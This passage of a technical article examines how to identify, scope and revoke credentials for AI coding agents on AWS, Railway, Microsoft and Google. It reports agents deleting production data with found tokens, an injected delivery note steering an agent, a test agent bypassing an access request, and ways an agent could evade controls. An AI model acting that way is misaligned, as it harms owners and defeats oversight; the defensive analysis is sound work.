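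AWS has two condition keys for telling an agent's request from a person's, both based on multi-factor authentication. `aws:MultiFactorAuthPresent` records whether the caller used a second factor, such as a code from a phone, to obtain the session. `aws:MultiFactorAuthAge` gives the number of seconds since the caller did so. An example policy in AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* lets users remove their own multi-factor device only if they have signed in with it during the past hour (3,600 seconds).

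The shop could create a role called `ProductionDeleteRole` and make it the only one that may delete production files. The role's trust policy, which determines who may assume it, could require a second factor within the past five minutes:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:user/dev" },
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
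    "Condition": {
      "NumericLessThanEquals": { "aws:MultiFactorAuthAge": "300" }
    }
  }]
}
```

If the condition key is absent, the comparison is false and AWS refuses the role. The absence now helps the team, but only because this is an allow statement with an ordinary comparison. Other combinations behave differently, as AWS's documentation explains. Long-term access keys, which are permanent credentials that developers often store on their laptops, are the difficult case because requests signed with them do not contain the multi-factor condition keys.

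| Statement testing `aws:MultiFactorAuthPresent` | Session with second factor | Temporary session without it | Long-term access key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny if `Bool` is `false` | not denied | denied | not denied |
| Deny if `BoolIfExists` is `false` | not denied | denied | denied |
| Allow if `Bool` is `true` | allowed | not allowed | not allowed |
| Allow if `BoolIfExists` is `true` | allowed | not allowed | allowed |

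AWS warns against the first version and recommends the second, but its visual policy editor produces the last version when a customer ticks "MFA required". That setting requires a second factor from people who sign in to the web console but not from programs with long-term keys. An agent on a laptop may well use such a key, in which case ticking the box would not make the agent provide a second factor.

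Even the correct version can let an agent through if a developer enters her code and then hands the agent her session, because the proof is still recent. If she has assumed `ProductionDeleteRole`, the agent can use that session until it expires, which may be long after the five-minute limit has passed. Shortening the limit helps less than it seems to, because an agent needs only seconds to act.

The rule is much stronger if the agent can't reach the verified session. The developer could assume the deletion role in a separate browser or on another machine, and keep the role's credentials out of the files and settings that the agent can read. She would then have to do the production deletion herself, which is the purpose of the rule.

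Requiring proof of a person can also block legitimate scripts. AWS notes that its recommended deny rule can break scripts that use long-term keys. A company with a nightly script that deletes old files would have to exempt that script, and an agent that found the script's credential could use the exemption too.

### Approving an agent once

A newer way of connecting to the AWS MCP Server has a person approve the agent program's access. Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "OAuth Authentication" Feature of the AWS MCP Server* (2026) dates it to 9 July 2026. The method uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access without sharing a password. The agent program sends the developer to an AWS page to sign in and approve the access. AWS then issues the program an access token that lasts up to an hour.

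The user approves the agent's access as a whole, not each action. AWS also issues a refresh token, and AWS's *Sign-In with OAuth 2.0* states that the program can use it to get new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. The agent can therefore keep working while the user is away. The approval doesn't necessarily involve a second factor either. In AWS's sample log entry for an approval, the multi-factor field is false.

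A program that already holds AWS credentials can also exchange them for a token without a person's approval, and AWS lists AI agents running automated workflows among the intended users of this method. AWS offers a condition key for the type of token request, `signin:OAuthGrantType`, so a company should be able to refuse these requests and accept only tokens that a person approved. But an agent that holds AWS credentials could still use them to call the API directly.

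OAuth is more useful for tracing an agent's access and ending it. AWS ties each approval to a sign-in session with its own identifier. Revoking an agent's refresh token stops it from getting new access tokens, but its current one can remain valid for up to an hour. To stop the agent immediately, AWS advises using a policy that denies requests from that session through the `aws:SignInSessionArn` key. This doesn't block the developer's other sessions.

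### Comparing the signals

Behaviour is another possible signal. Agents can work much faster than people, and AWS suggests alarms for unusual activity. But deployment scripts are fast too, and measuring speed wouldn't have flagged the single request that deleted the PocketOS database. AWS's global condition keys include the time of a request but not the rate of requests, so an IAM policy can't use them to set a condition on speed.

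Giving the agent its own principal avoids much of the guesswork about whether a request came from the agent or a person, because every request the agent signs, including those from a shell, then includes its identity.

| Signal | Who sets it | Can it be missing? | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client name (`aws:UserAgent`) | The calling program | No, but it can be false | A deny for one agent's name misses an agent that gives another |
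| Behaviour, such as speed | Nobody; an observer infers it from past requests | Yes, a single deletion has no pattern | An alarm comes too late or not at all |
| Session tag | The program that opens the session | Yes, if the code omits it or the agent calls AWS directly | "Deny if tagged" lets the call through; "allow only if tagged" refuses it |
| Provider-added key (`aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`) | AWS, in its own MCP servers | Yes, on direct calls and probably after another service takes over under its own role | A deny that tests for `true` lets the call through; one that uses only `StringNotEquals` also blocks people |
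| Separate principal | The customer creates it, and AWS checks its credential | Yes, if the agent uses a person's credential instead | AWS treats the request as that person's |

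## Should an agent borrow a person's identity or have its own?

The shop team can choose among three arrangements for its staging agent. With impersonation, the agent uses the developer's credential and AWS records only `DeveloperRole`, as it did in the staging repair. The agent can instead have its own identity, such as a `repair-agent` role, and sign every request with it no matter who asked for the work. With delegation, the agent uses its own identity to act for a particular person, and the provider records both identities.

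Impersonation needs almost no setup, but it gives the agent all of the developer's permissions and stops working when her session expires or she leaves the company. Recurring work, such as deleting old log files every night, therefore needs an identity that doesn't depend on one employee. The second level of AWS's maturity scale for agent security includes a dedicated role for each agent and logs that separate agents' activity from people's. The third level adds company-wide policies that help keep agents from assuming human roles.

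An agent with its own identity causes a different problem once it takes requests from people. Suppose `repair-agent` may read the billing log and an intern may not. The intern can ask the agent what the log contains, and AWS will allow the agent's request because it checks only the agent's permissions. Hardy's compiler overwrote a billing file for much the same reason. Delegation prevents this if the provider also checks the person's permissions.

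### Which permissions apply

Let P be the set of operations the person may perform and A the set the agent may perform. Impersonation gives the agent P, and its own identity gives it A. Under delegation it should get only the operations in both sets, written P ∩ A. For the shop, that works out as follows:

| Operation | Developer may | `repair-agent` may | Impersonation | Own identity | Delegation |
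|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file in `shop-staging` | yes | yes | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Delete a file in `shop-production` | yes | no | allowed | denied | denied |
| Read the billing log | no | yes | denied | allowed | denied |

If the developer consents to only part of this for one job, it narrows further to P ∩ A ∩ S, where S is the scope of her consent.

The benefit depends on A being smaller than P. If a team copies the developer's policies onto `repair-agent`, the overlap is P again. The delivery note from the prompt injection example still works within the overlap, so a stranger could have the agent empty the staging container.

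Companies often describe the goal more loosely. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should inherit at most that employee's permissions, and that many jobs require fewer, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). Impersonation already keeps an agent within the limit of the employee's permissions.

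### How one token can carry two identities

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, covered delegation in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, or RFC 8693, in January 2020. It predates today's agents and applies to any program that acts for someone. For the staging repair, the exchange would go like this:

1. The developer signs in, and the agent program receives a token that represents her. The standard calls this the subject token.
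2. The agent has a token that proves its own identity, the actor token.
3. The agent program sends both to the company's authorization server, and names the service it wants to reach and the scope it needs.
4. The server checks both tokens, decides whether this agent may act for this person, and issues a new token.

The contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
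  "aud": "https://files.shop.example",
  "exp": 1796205600,
  "scope": "staging.read staging.delete",
  "sub": "dev@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "repair-agent" }
}
```

The top-level `sub` field identifies the developer as the subject, and `act` identifies the agent as the actor. The other fields give the issuer, the intended service, the expiry time and the scope. The server signs the token, so the agent can't remove itself from `act` or add to the scope without invalidating the signature.

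A server can also use the standard for impersonation by returning a token that identifies only the developer. RFC 8693 defines how a token can carry both identities, but it doesn't require the P ∩ A rule and leaves the permissions to the server and the receiving API. An API could accept the token above, log both identities and still check only the developer's permissions. A customer therefore has to find out whether a provider records the actor and how it uses that identity.

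AWS's ordinary APIs don't accept a token like this directly, but a program can exchange an identity token for a temporary role session with `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity`. The exchange has to preserve information about the agent. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows a way to do this for agents on engineers' laptops, using a recently improved AWS feature that carries details from a company's identity provider into CloudTrail.

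Steele's method relies on identifying information that coding agents provide to the tools they launch. When Claude Code launches a tool, it sets an environment variable, a named value that the tool can read, containing the session's identifier. Other agents set similar variables. The company's identity provider can then issue a token that records whether it is for a human or an agent, which agent, and which session. The session identifier is especially useful because the team can use it to find the transcript behind a deletion in the log.

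Steele considers agents reasonably easy to detect because they are generally not malicious and don't try to hide. That is fair for tracing accidents, but an agent with a shell could clear the variable before it asks for a credential. A deny rule based on the variable would therefore have the same weakness as the session tags that customers add themselves.

### Passing work to a sub-agent

Agents increasingly start other agents. Suppose `repair-agent` starts a sub-agent called `log-reader` to go through the error log. Under RFC 8693, another exchange can produce a token with nested actors:

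```json
"sub": "dev@shop.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "log-reader",
  "act": { "sub": "repair-agent" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the current request, and earlier actors are nested inside it. Under the standard, an API making an access decision must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information.

The shop might want to refuse any deletion if an agent earlier in the chain reads customers' text, since that agent could have picked up an injected instruction. An API that follows RFC 8693 can't refuse for that reason. The team can get a similar effect by removing deletion from the scope whenever such an agent passes work on, because the scope is a top-level field, which the API can check.

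The chain also depends on every agent asking for a new token. If `repair-agent` hands its own token to `log-reader`, the sub-agent can usually use it, and the log will show `repair-agent`.

Requesting a new token for every sub-agent means a trip to the server each time. Macaroons, a token design that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues at Google and elsewhere published in 2014, avoid that trip. Whoever holds a macaroon can add restrictions to it offline, and nobody who receives the restricted version can take them off. The method uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. The provider holds a secret key k and starts the token, and each restriction then uses the previous code as its key:

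```
t0 = HMAC(k,  "token 81")
t1 = HMAC(t0, "container = shop-staging")
t2 = HMAC(t1, "action = read")
```

`repair-agent` holds `t1`. To give `log-reader` read-only access, it computes `t2` and passes on the token number, the two restrictions and `t2`. To drop the last restriction, `log-reader` would need `t1`, which it can't recover from `t2`. It could still add a restriction by computing `t3`. When a request arrives, the provider repeats the calculation from k and checks that the codes match and that the request satisfies every restriction.

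Macaroons resemble Hardy's capabilities in that the token itself carries the right to act. They work only where the provider supports them. Fly.io, a hosting provider, uses them for its API tokens, but AWS's IAM does not. The restrictions also offer no protection if the sub-agent can open a file containing the original broad token.

IETF participants have also proposed changes to OAuth for agents. In their 2025 draft on user authorization for AI agents, Senarath and Dissanayaka add a field to the sign-in request that identifies the agent, so the consent page shows the user which agent will act for her. Plain token exchange doesn't guarantee this, because the server may decide by its own rules whether to issue a token. Another proposal, transaction tokens, attaches a short-lived signed record to a request as it passes between a company's internal services. An extension for agents would identify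 both the agent and the person in that record. IETF drafts are only proposals, and they expire after six months unless renewed.

### What AWS's OAuth sign-in passes to an agent

AWS's OAuth sign-in for its MCP server, introduced in July 2026, falls between impersonation and delegation. The developer approves the agent program once, on a page that names it. If she is already signed in, AWS can reuse that session, so the approval may take a single click.

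The agent gets exactly the developer's existing permissions (P in the notation above). AWS's instructions include no step for selecting a smaller set, so the team has to narrow the agent's access through policies, for example with the MCP condition keys.

P can be very large. AWS also lets the root user approve an agent and notes that the root user needs no extra permissions to do so. A small-company founder who still signs in as root could give an agent full access to the account in a browser window.

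The CloudTrail log is closer to delegation because it identifies both the developer and the agent program. When the developer approves an agent, CloudTrail records her role, the program's client identifier and the address that received the result. An administrator can use the sign-in session's identifier to match a later call to that program, although the call's principal is still the developer's role. Administrators can also use the `signin:OAuthClientId` condition key to limit approvals to listed programs.

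AWS protects the tokens fairly well. It ties each access token to one agent program, one MCP server and one user session. The token contains encrypted AWS credentials, which the agent program can't read and so can't reuse in a shell. A refresh token lasts up to 12 hours and works once, after which AWS replaces it. If anyone presents a used refresh token, AWS invalidates every token for that session, which limits what a thief can do with a copy.

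AWS also revokes refresh tokens when the user's password changes, someone revokes the session, or an IAM policy attached to the principal changes. If several developers share `DeveloperRole`, they would presumably all have to approve their agents again after an unrelated edit to one of its policies.

### AWS IAM for Agents

AWS announced IAM for Agents at the re:Invent conference on 1 December 2026. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reports that every agent and sub-agent will get a verifiable identity with its own credentials. The next day, KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* found few details in AWS's briefing, which gave no price or general release date. KBY could not tell how the new identities would relate to customers' existing roles and policies.

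The early descriptions don't quite agree on the identity model either. inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* describes an agent with its own identity instead of a human employee's permissions. AWS, in a briefing quoted by KBY, promises each agent an identity "with no more access than the person it's working for". To enforce that limit, AWS would have to know on each request which person the agent is working for and what that person may do. Neither article explains how AWS would know this.

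Around the same time, AWS released a preview that gives verifiable identities to agents and other running programs, which AWS calls workloads. Customers can use it to tell apart agents operating under the same IAM role, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. The service that runs an agent supplies facts about it as evidence of its identity, a process called attestation. Customers can use the identities in access policies and find them in CloudTrail.

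*AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) describes how the preview works and points to AWS's documentation for it. AWS compares the facts about a running program with a template the customer has defined, then issues a short-lived credential that follows SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs. The credential is either a signed token, which lasts at most an hour, or a certificate, which lasts 12 hours by default, though an administrator can shorten this to one hour. A company can manage the identities centrally for all its accounts.

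The preview is probably the working part of IAM for Agents, though neither Biometric Update nor 林 uses that name. If so, it differs from the keynote in two important ways. First, it supports agents on EKS and on AgentCore, AWS's hosting service for agents, but not the staging agent on the developer's laptop. Grigorev's agent also ran on a laptop. Second, it distinguishes agents *within* a role, so it appears to add identities to existing roles without replacing them. KBY had written that this design would make it more urgent for customers to review their broad roles.

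AgentCore already had an earlier kind of workload identity. According to AWS's *understanding agent identities*, AWS creates these automatically for agents deployed there, and customers can also create them by hand, for example to give one agent separate identities in different environments. An agent uses this identity to get a token that lets it access stored credentials. The new identities are more useful for permissions because an access policy can check them.

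IAM Credential Broker, a separate AWS preview, can supply an agent with credentials for outside services such as Salesforce, Snowflake, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, according to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*. When the agent acts for a user, it has only that user's access in the outside system. With OAuth, the agent receives short-lived access tokens while the broker keeps the underlying credentials. The user approves once and the broker renews the tokens in the background, so the user is again approving the agent's access as a whole.

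### Microsoft's and Google's designs

In Microsoft Entra Agent ID, each agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. The blueprint holds the credential and obtains tokens for the identities created from it, which have no passwords or keys of their own. This makes it practical to have many agents of one kind, and an administrator can set rules for all of them through the blueprint. However, someone who steals the blueprint's credential could obtain tokens for all of its agents.

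An agent in Entra can act as itself or for a signed-in user. When it acts for a user, it can use only the permissions that it has been granted and the user also holds. Microsoft has long applied the same rule to apps with delegated permissions. Entra can also pair an agent with its own user account, for work such as reading the agent's own mailbox. This is the least familiar of the three options, and it brings back some of the confusion about which accounts belong to people.

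Google Cloud also uses SPIFFE to give each agent on its hosted agent runtime an identity, and customers can grant permissions directly to that identity. Unlike a Google service account, the identity isn't shared by several programs by default, and nobody can create a long-lived key for it. Google also binds the agent's access tokens to the agent's certificate, so a token copied to another machine doesn't work there. If Railway had bound its tokens this way, the token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file would have been useless without the matching key.

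Each of the three companies' agent identities is easiest to use inside that company's own systems. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that large companies will need to govern agents across several clouds and applications together, which she thinks the industry hasn't fully solved. A shared standard such as SPIFFE helps one provider recognise another's agent, but the provider receiving the agent's request still has to decide what the agent may do.

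### Short-lived agents, shared agents and departed owners

An agent may start thousands of sub-agents that each run for seconds. Creating a role for each one would be impractical, because roles are lasting objects whose policies somebody has to maintain. Templates and blueprints handle the number of identities, but deciding what counts as a separate agent is harder. Attestation identifies a running program, such as a container on EKS. If `repair-agent` creates 20 sub-agents inside its own program, each a separate conversation with a model, the service running it can detect only one program. To give every sub-agent an identity, as promised in the keynote, the agent software would then have to report which sub-agent made each call, and AWS would have to trust that report.

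A shared agent has to respect different people's rights. On AgentCore, an agent's execution role applies to everything it does, and AWS says that the runtime settings can't narrow it for a single invocation. Suppose a support agent serves Alice, who may refund orders, and Bob, who may only view them. The role needs the refund permission to serve Alice, but it would also permit a refund that Bob asks for. AWS suggests that the agent request temporary credentials with tighter limits, so the agent's code must pick the right limits for each user.

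Another method is to send proof of the user's identity with each request. Teleport, a company that sells access software, attaches a signed token to an agent's outgoing requests. The token contains the user's identity and roles and is valid for about an hour. Teleport points out that the services receiving these requests can check the signature themselves instead of trusting the agent to say who is asking. But those services must be built to check it, and most cloud APIs accept only their own credentials.

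Neither method controls what the agent remembers. If the agent reads a customer's refund history for Alice and keeps it in a conversation or memory store that it also uses for Bob, it can repeat the history to Bob without making an API call that a provider could refuse. A shared chat channel is harder to handle because RFC 8693 supports only one subject. When Alice and Bob use the agent together, someone has to decide whether it acts for one of them or only within the rights they share.

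When an agent's owner leaves and the company closes her account, an agent that impersonates her should lose access, which may break a job that others rely on. An agent with its own identity keeps running. In Teleport's example, Alice leaves, but the tools she could invoke still work for anyone who uses the same agent, because the role behind them was never tied to her.

Microsoft requires each agent identity to have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for deciding whether the agent should still exist. Its governance tools can transfer that duty to the sponsor's manager. A post on AWS's partner blog describes a SailPoint product that finds a company's agents, assigns them owners and schedules access reviews. A named owner is only useful if they know what the agent is for, and a manager who inherits 40 agents at once will probably approve them all.

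### Revoking access while the agent is working

Revoking an agent's access rarely stops it immediately. After an administrator revokes an AWS refresh token, the access token can keep working for up to an hour unless the administrator also denies the session by policy. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an agent could do similar damage before its token expires.

Sub-agents can extend the delay. RFC 8693 doesn't generally link a new token's validity to that of the tokens exchanged for it. If `log-reader` has already received its own token, revoking `repair-agent`'s token may leave `log-reader` running. An authorization server can revoke `log-reader`'s token too, but the standard leaves that to each implementation. Very short token lifetimes are the simplest protection, but they mean more requests to the server and more failed tasks when it is unavailable.

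A gateway that checks every call can block an agent before its token expires. Delta Air Lines built one that blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*. A gateway can't block calls that bypass it, and a slow evaluation would delay the block.

Stopping an agent can also leave its work half done. If the shop's agent has deleted an old database server but not yet created the new one, cutting its access prolongs the outage, and a person has to finish the job.

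### Whether a separate identity is worth the trouble

KBY Technologies argues that an agent with a broad role can reach everything the role can reach, however its identity is labeled. The incidents support this. A separate identity would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent used a different credential that it had found. It also would not have saved Grigorev's course platform if the agent's own role had permission to destroy it. Grigorev did not need a separate identity to trace the action, because he already knew which agent had destroyed the platform.

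*Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta, a director of applied science in AWS's identity group, as saying during re:Invent that "an agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions". If a laptop holds a developer's credential alongside the agent's, the agent can in effect pick its permissions by choosing which credential to use. Giving `repair-agent` its own role helps only if the team also moves the developer's credential somewhere the agent can't access it.

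Giving an agent its own identity mostly helps after something goes wrong. Suppose the shop runs ten agents under `ShopToolsRole` and one of them starts deleting files. If all ten appear in the log only as `ShopToolsRole`, the team first has to find out which one is responsible. It then has to cut off the role's active sessions, which AWS's standard method does with a policy that denies every session issued before a given time. That also stops the other nine agents and any person using the role. If each agent had its own role, the team could stop only the one deleting files.

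With AWS's new workload identities, the team could deny access to one of the ten agents by identity even if they all kept the shared role. But the others would still have a role broad enough for all ten jobs, so the next mistake could do just as much damage. Giving an agent its own role also lets the team grant it narrower permissions. The team cannot remove production deletion from `DeveloperRole` without affecting the developer, but it can create `repair-agent` without that permission.

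## How far can a credential be narrowed?

The shop team can leave production deletion out of `repair-agent`'s role because AWS policies can name one operation on one storage container. Some other providers offer a much coarser choice. Limits on a credential are of four kinds:

- Place: the account, project or environment where the credential works.
- Operation: what its holder may do there, such as read, write or delete.
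- Resource: the individual container, database or file that the holder may act on.
- Time: how long the provider accepts the credential.

With tight limits of all four kinds, the staging agent could delete one cache file in staging during the next few minutes and do nothing else. But the limits are independent, so a credential that covers only one project may still permit every operation in it.

### Railway's four credentials

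A Railway workspace holds a team's projects, and each project can have separate environments, such as staging and production. Railway's *Public API* describes account, workspace and project tokens, which customers create in the dashboard, and OAuth tokens, which an application receives when a user approves it. The documentation describes no way to restrict any of them to a single volume.

| Credential | Place | Operations | Time | Stops a staging agent from deleting a production volume? |
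|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can access | Whatever its owner may do | Until someone deletes it | Only if its owner may not delete volumes |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Equivalent to an admin's | Until someone deletes it | No |
| Project token | One environment in one project | No choice offered | Until someone deletes it | Yes, if it is a staging token |
| OAuth token | Workspaces or projects that the user selects | Viewer, member or admin level | One hour, renewable | Yes, at viewer or member level |

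A project token for staging is the simplest protection. With that token, Railway would refuse a request to delete the production volume even if the agent sent the right ID. A project token for production wouldn't block that request, because the customer can't choose which operations the token permits.

OAuth comes closest to a limit on operations. According to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*, a token with the `project:member` scope has the same access as a person with that role. Members can configure services but can't delete services, volumes or projects, according to Railway's *Changelog #0263* (2025). A member-level OAuth token could therefore probably have managed PocketOS's domains without being able to delete its data. However, Abdelwahab describes OAuth as a method for third-party applications, so a developer who needs a token for a small domain script is unlikely to consider it.

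A team can also narrow an account token by creating it from a less powerful account. When mariocodesforfun asked on Railway's forum for a read-only token, a reply said that tokens should inherit the user's access. The team could invite a separate user for its agent, make that user a member, and create the token from that user's account. A workspace token can't be narrowed this way because it represents the workspace instead of a person. Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to admin access. It covers fewer places than an account token, but it may permit more operations than an ordinary member's account token.

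### What Railway has changed since April 2026

Railway's public documentation still lists only the four credentials that Abdelwahab described in April, with no narrower tokens added since the PocketOS incident. After the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced the 48-hour delay on deletions, which applies to every token.

In August 2026, Railway introduced access groups, which let a workspace's admins decide which members can see which projects (*Changelog #0303*). The limits also apply when a member uses the API or Railway's MCP server. But a workspace token can still reach every project, and access groups are available only to customers on certain committed spending plans.

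Railway's sign-in guide for AI agents includes an OAuth scope, `project:admin`, that is missing from the list in *Scopes & User Consent*. The scope may be new, or the list may be incomplete. Either way, it permits more than `project:member`, so it doesn't help a customer who wants a narrower credential.

### AWS's four layers

AWS customers can write much more precise limits, and different people can set them. The role policy grants access, and the other three layers in this table can only reduce it.

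| Layer | What it limits | Who sets it | Available if the customer can't change the agent's code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role policy | One role | The team that manages the role | Yes |
| Permission boundary | The most that one role can ever permit | Usually a security team | Yes |
| Service control policy | The most that any principal in an account, or group of accounts, can do | A central governance team | Yes |
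| Session policy | One temporary session of a role | The program that opens the session | Only if the customer controls a server that opens the session |

The agent gets only the permissions that the role policy, permissions boundary, service control policy and session policy all allow.

A permission boundary guards against later mistakes. If a colleague attaches an administrator policy to `repair-agent`, R becomes very large, but the agent still can't exceed B. A service control policy does the same for a whole account, including roles created later.

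Many teams use a ready-made coding agent and can't change its code. They can still write a narrow role and put a boundary on it, but the developer chooses which role the agent uses by naming it in a settings file. AWS points out that, of these controls, only this choice depends on the developer's cooperation. If she enters `DeveloperRole`, the boundary on `repair-agent` has no effect. A boundary on `DeveloperRole` would limit both the agent and her own work.

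A service control policy applies whichever role she picks. Because the shop's staging and production share an account, a rule against deleting production files would also block the people who sometimes have to delete them. The company could exempt a role reserved for that job, or move `shop-production` to its own account, where a strict rule would be less likely to interfere with staging work.

Teams that write their own agent or MCP server can also use session policies. AWS recommends a separate session for each tool call, with only the permissions the tool needs. For example, a tool that reads error logs can get a read-only session, while a repair tool gets one with write access.

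### From 12 permissions to 2

Suppose `ShopToolsRole`, which the shop's own MCP server uses, may read, write and delete files in four containers. That makes 3 × 4 = 12 permissions. The security team attaches a boundary that allows only reading and writing, which leaves 2 × 4 = 8. When the developer asks for the staging repair, the server opens a session limited to reading and writing in `shop-staging`:

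```python
sts.assume_role(
    RoleArn="arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/ShopToolsRole",
    RoleSessionName="staging-repair",
    DurationSeconds=3600,
    Policy="""{
      "Version": "2012-10-17",
      "Statement": [{
        "Effect": "Allow",
        "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
        "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-staging/*"
      }]
    }""",
)
```

| Container | Role policy alone | With the boundary | With the session policy too |
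|---|---|---|---|
| `shop-staging` | read, write, delete | read, write | read, write |
| `shop-production` | read, write, delete | read, write | none |
| `shop-logs` | read, write, delete | read, write | none |
| `shop-backups` | read, write, delete | read, write | none |
| Permissions left | 12 | 8 | 2 |

Adding `s3:DeleteObject` to the session policy would still leave two permissions, because the boundary doesn't allow deletion. The agent in the staging repair could no longer delete the corrupted cache file, but it could fix the checkout by overwriting the file with a valid one. Allowing overwrites is also a weakness in the boundary, because an agent with eight permissions can still destroy a production file by writing an empty one over it, unless the container keeps old versions.

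The last step, from eight permissions to two, depends on the program that opens the session. If the agent can run commands on the same machine as the MCP server, it may be able to use the server's own credential to open another session of `ShopToolsRole` without the session policy, which would give it all eight permissions. The server therefore has to run somewhere the agent can't reach. The boundary is attached to the role and applies to every session, so the agent can't avoid it by opening a new one.

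### Naming one action on one resource

An OAuth scope is a short label that an application requests and a user approves, such as Railway's `project:member` or the `staging.delete` scope in the shop's earlier token. In practice, scopes name broad categories, though a provider could define one for every file. With `staging.delete`, the agent could delete any file in staging, not only the cache file.

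Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9396, replaces the label with a structured description. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* recommends it for giving an agent one action on one resource. For the staging repair, the agent program would send the authorization server something like this in a field called `authorization_details`:

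```json
[
  {
    "type": "shop_file",
    "locations": ["https://files.shop.example"],
    "actions": ["delete"],
    "identifier": "shop-staging/checkout-cache.json"
  }
]
```

The `type` field tells the server how to interpret the rest, and `locations` gives the API that will receive the token. The provider decides which types exist and which actions each one has. It then has to build support for them in several places:

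1. The authorization server has to check that the request is valid and that this user may delegate this action.
2. The consent page has to describe the action in words the user understands.
3. The server has to put the approved details in the token, or store them where the API can look them up.
4. The API has to work out which action and resource each incoming call involves, and refuse any call that doesn't match.

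The last step can require substantial changes to an existing API. Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which every request goes to the same web address and names the operation in its body, so a check on the address alone can't distinguish adding a domain from deleting a volume. A GraphQL request can also contain several operations, and Railway would have to check each one.

Before an agent program uses a token, it has to confirm that the server's response includes the approved details, because the server might not support the extension. OAuth servers ignore fields they don't recognise, so an older server might issue a token with its default scope instead.

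The extension doesn't limit how many times the agent can use the permission either. In the Biometric Update article, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes a design in which the receiving system accepts each approved request only once. If the agent retries because the first reply got lost, the system returns the original result without repeating the action. Vuppala began thinking about this after a test agent, told that a deadline was near, skipped the access request it was supposed to file and tried to change the permission directly.

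AWS customers can already get similar precision without the OAuth extension. A session policy can allow `s3:DeleteObject` on `shop-staging/checkout-cache.json` and nothing else. However, the customer's code generates the session policy, while the extension lets a user see and approve the details.

### What a short lifetime achieves

Railway's OAuth access tokens last an hour, as does the session in the example above, so anyone who finds a copy of one in a log the next day can't use it. A one-hour limit might well have saved PocketOS's data. The deletion took only nine seconds, but the domain token would probably have expired before the agent found it.

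But a short lifetime does little to protect against mistakes an agent makes while its token is valid. An agent could make 400 nine-second deletions in an hour, or 33 in five minutes.

Many one-hour tokens come with a refresh token that lasts much longer. According to Railway's *Login & Tokens*, a refresh token is valid for a year, and each replacement is valid for another full year, so an application that keeps renewing its access may never need to ask the user again. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the software company KloudStax, calls a refresh token that the agent can read "a long-lived secret by another name". He recommends tying tokens to the machine that requested them, as Google does for its hosted agents.

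Railway's documentation is inconsistent about how quickly an application's tokens stop working after a user withdraws its access. *Authorized Apps* describes all the tokens as invalid immediately, but according to the sign-in guide for agents, access tokens may work for up to another hour. Customers should plan for access to continue for that hour. The guide describes deletion of account, workspace and project tokens as immediate.

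None of the four kinds of limit controls how much an agent can create or spend. A credential that lets an agent start one server normally lets it start a thousand. Thakker describes agents on one engineer's account that spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours, nearly $14,000 an hour on average. If a person had been required to renew the credential every hour, someone might have noticed the spending much sooner.

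### Keeping the credential away from the agent

A credential proxy is a separate program that receives the agent's request, adds the credential and forwards the request to the provider. The agent never holds the credential and so can't leak it. In the arrangement that Thakker considers strongest, the proxy first verifies which agent is calling, then obtains a short-lived credential for that one call.

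Some providers accept only a fixed key, which only a proxy can keep from the agent. If a proxy on another machine had held PocketOS's domain token, the agent could not have found the token on the laptop. A proxy on the same machine offers much less protection, because an agent with a shell may be able to read the proxy's files.

The confused-deputy problem remains, because the outsider can misuse a credential without seeing it. If the outsider uses the delivery note to persuade the staging agent to empty `shop-production`, the proxy adds a valid credential to the agent's request.

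To prevent this, the proxy has to refuse requests that don't belong to the agent's job. A list of approved web addresses isn't enough for Railway, where adding a domain and deleting a volume use the same address. The proxy has to read the request body and block `volumeDelete`. This would limit which operations the agent can perform, which Railway's own tokens don't do.

A proxy that uses one credential for every agent also makes the agents look the same in the provider's log, as a shared role does. Anyone who takes control of the proxy can use every credential it holds. Thakker advises treating the proxy like any other powerful system, with an identity for each agent and minimal permissions.

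Railway's remote MCP server also keeps account and project tokens off the developer's disk. The user signs in through a browser and selects the workspaces or projects to share, and the agent program receives a short-lived token. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong resource, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

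### Why broad credentials persist

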